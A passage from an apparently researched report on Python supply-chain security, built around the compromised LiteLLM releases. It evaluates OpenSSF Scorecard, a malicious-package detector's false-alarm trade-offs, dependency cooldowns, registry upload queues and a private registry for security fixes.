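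The result for open flaws is partly circular, because the overall score appears to include Scorecard's Vulnerabilities check, which also supplied the flaw counts. For nearly three-quarters of the repositories, the checks on GitHub pipelines were inconclusive, which typically leaves ten checks with a total weight of 57.5. In such a repository, going from no open flaws to ten lowers the overall score by 75/57.5, or 1.3 points, even if the project is run the same way. That is a large drop, given that about 90% of the repositories scored 3.6 or less.

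A separate analysis of twelve individual checks is more convincing. The checks explained 38% of the variation in open flaws. Active maintenance and protected branches were associated with fewer flaws, while code review was associated with more, perhaps because reviewers find them. Neither study tested whether any score predicts a hijacked release, so the developers of the document service have little basis for turning a Scorecard result into a probability of a hijack.

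LiteLLM would be an obvious test case, but nobody seems to have published its score from before March 2026, although OpenSSF keeps past scores in a public dataset. The checks suggest that the score would have been a poor warning. LiteLLM ran an unpinned copy of Trivy in a pipeline on CircleCI, a build service separate from GitHub. The Pinned-Dependencies check mainly searches GitHub pipelines, Dockerfiles and shell scripts, so it could have missed the weakness unless one of those files also installed Trivy.

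The October compromise would have been even harder to predict, because the signatures and publishing method that the attacker exploited would have counted in LiteLLM's favour.

### Detecting malicious packages

Detectors examine each release instead of the project behind it. *One Detector Fits All*, by Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, describes one for Python developed at the French institute EURECOM and the software company SAP. The detector counts features of the code, such as web addresses, encoded strings and calls that run commands, and looks for suspicious sequences, such as reading a file and then contacting the network. A model trained on thousands of malicious and harmless packages combines these into a score, and the user chooses the minimum score that raises an alert.

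Choosing that threshold is difficult because malicious releases are rare. Over 37 days in 2025, the researchers collected nearly 92,000 PyPI releases, of which 216 were malicious, or about one in 425. If $\pi$ is the share that are malicious, $r$ the share of those that the detector catches, and $f$ the share of harmless releases that it flags, then the share of alerts that are real is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)f}$$

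At one setting, the detector caught 180 of the 216 and flagged fewer than one in 100 harmless releases. But that still meant 781 false alarms, so only 180 of its 961 alerts, or 19%, were correct.

The team tested several settings on PyPI and on 1,596 releases of packages that a large software company used. The first column gives the false-alarm rate each setting was meant to allow.

| Allowed false-alarm rate | Caught on PyPI, of 216 | False alarms on PyPI | Real share of PyPI alerts | False alarms at the company |
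|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 208 | 27,478 | 0.75% | 130 |
| 10% | 196 | 9,152 | 2.1% | 46 |
| 1% | 180 | 781 | 18.7% | 2 |
| 0.1% | 92 | 81 | 53.2% | 0 |

PyPI started a malware scanner in 2020 and abandoned it two years later because of false alarms. PyPI's maintainers told earlier researchers that they could spend about 20 minutes a week on alerts. At one minute per alert, they would spend about 15 minutes a week on false alarms with the 0.1% setting, but it would miss more than half of the malicious releases. With the 1% setting, they would spend nearly two and a half hours a week on false alarms.

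The company could use the 10% setting because it had far fewer releases to check. Its 46 false alarms came to 1.24 a day. However, nobody attacked any of its packages during the test, so the study doesn't show how many attacks the detector would have caught there. Suppose one in 100,000 releases of established packages is malicious. At the company's false-alarm rate, its staff would review about 2,900 false alarms for every hijacked release. At a minute each, that is only 48 hours of work over several years, but a person who has dismissed thousands of alerts may well dismiss the real one too.

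The detection rates on PyPI may also be too high to apply to hijacked releases. Many malicious packages on PyPI contain little besides malware, whereas a hijacked gateway consists mostly of legitimate code that already reads keys and contacts the network, so a few extra lines would barely change the counts. The researchers also identified malicious releases from public databases and their own detectors' alerts, so malware that both missed counts as harmless.

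Disguising malicious packages cut detection from 95% to 24% at a 1% false-alarm rate. The disguises were automatic rewrites that didn't change what the code did, such as encoding a web address or replacing `os.system` with a less recognisable way of calling the same function. Training the model on disguised examples raised detection to 87%, but only against the same kinds of disguise.

Retraining helped less on real packages. In an earlier 80-day collection, the two versions of the detector together found 66 disguised malicious packages, of which the retrained version found 65 and the original 59. Among 188 undisguised packages, the retrained version found 181 and the original 183. Retraining seems worthwhile, and the gap would grow if attackers disguised their code more thoroughly. Compiled malware, like that in LiteLLM's October release, is also a problem for a detector that reads Python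 source code.

Even a correct alert helps only if someone acts on it. GCVE's *MAL-2026-2144* (2026) shows that OpenSSF's automated Package Analysis project reported LiteLLM 1.82.8 as malicious at 11:15 on 24 March. If that time is in UTC, the report came 23 minutes after the upload and well before a user first reported the package to PyPI. PyPI didn't quarantine the package until about two hours later.

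### Waiting before installing a release

A team can refuse to install a version until it has been public for some days, which gives detectors and other people time to catch malicious code. William Woodruff called this a "dependency cooldown" in an essay, which *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* (Willison, 2025) recommended. The argument is that people usually discover malicious releases quickly. Eight of ten recent attacks lasted less than a week, according to a count in *Package Managers Need to Cool Down* (Nesbitt, 2026). A one-day wait would have kept out all three of LiteLLM's malicious versions.

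Installers have adopted the idea quickly. uv added support for relative waits, such as seven days, in December 2025 (Willison, 2026). npm followed in February 2026, and pip, which at first accepted only fixed dates, did so in April.

A wait also delays security fixes, and a week could have been too long for LiteLLM's database flaw. uv lets users set a different wait for individual packages, which helps if someone notices that a fix is urgent. In the document service, a fix for the PDF parser should skip the wait, but one for the numerical library's old file format can wait. A person should confirm that an urgent release is genuine, because an attacker could easily label malware as a security fix.

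Critics also doubt that waiting works as well as its supporters say. insanitybit (2025), in *on dependency cooldowns*, accepts that it is easy but not that it really solves the problem of malicious dependencies. A patient attacker could publish malware that stays inactive until the wait is over. Datadog raised this risk, and ActiveState, in *beyond dependency cooldowns*, expects the tactic to become normal if enough people wait. A scanner could still find such malware during the delay, but users would have no stolen passwords or crashing computers to alert them.

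Paterson objects on moral grounds in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that people who wait benefit when others install the malware first and are harmed. If everybody waited a week, the first victims would appear a week later. Paterson adds that a project's cooldown setting is easy to bypass by accident, since a developer who runs `pip install litellm` outside the project may get the newest version immediately.

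One reply in the forum discussion *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead* is that automated scanners can find most of these attacks within hours or days without anyone being infected. The hijacking of axios, a JavaScript library for web requests, supports this. The malicious version was available for about three hours, but the security company Socket flagged it within about six minutes, according to Heffner in *patch fast let it bake*. The March compromise of LiteLLM supports both sides, because Package Analysis flagged the malware automatically but the public warning came from a victim, Callum McMahon.

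The free-rider objection therefore seems right about attacks that scanners miss and mostly wrong about the rest. It also gives the invented company little reason to install releases on their first day, since a small team without a detector would probably have its keys stolen without discovering the malware for everybody else.

Paterson would prefer the registry to hold every new release in an upload queue before anyone can install it. Meanwhile, scanners could examine the release, volunteers could test it, and the registry could notify all the maintainers, one of whom might notice that nobody had authorised it. The Debian version of Linux already makes packages wait 2 to 10 days before they enter its "testing" edition, and its security team speeds up urgent fixes. Paterson suggests that PyPI could pay for a queue partly by charging companies for faster reviews.

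A queue would protect people who have never heard of cooldowns and those who, like McMahon, install a package without knowing it. But Paterson also wants the registry to display the changes in each queued release. If a release fixed a security flaw, attackers could study the flaw before users could install the fix, so urgent fixes would need a faster or private route.

### Private fixes for the most severe flaws

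In late 2026, LiteLLM opened a private registry where organisations can get fixes for its most severe flaws before it publishes the patches and security advisories. It argues that attackers with AI agents can use a public patch to work out how to exploit a flaw before users have upgraded. It still promises to release every fix publicly. The registry's first large test may be a set of flaws found by the security company Trail of Bits and independent researchers. LiteLLM said it would ship those fixes over three to four weeks, with the most severe going to the private registry first.

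Organisations with access could install an urgent fix early and still wait a week before installing ordinary releases, which could remove much of the conflict between waiting and updating. Everyone else would keep running the flawed version, and their scanners would not flag it because no advisory or CVE record would be public yet. They may be no worse off than before the flaw was discovered, as long as no attacker gets the private fix and compares it with the public version. This becomes harder to prevent as more organisations get access.

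The private registry is another update channel. If an attacker took it over, its users could install malware that public scanners and volunteers could not have examined. The document service's developers could reduce this risk by testing a private release on a machine without real provider keys before deploying it.
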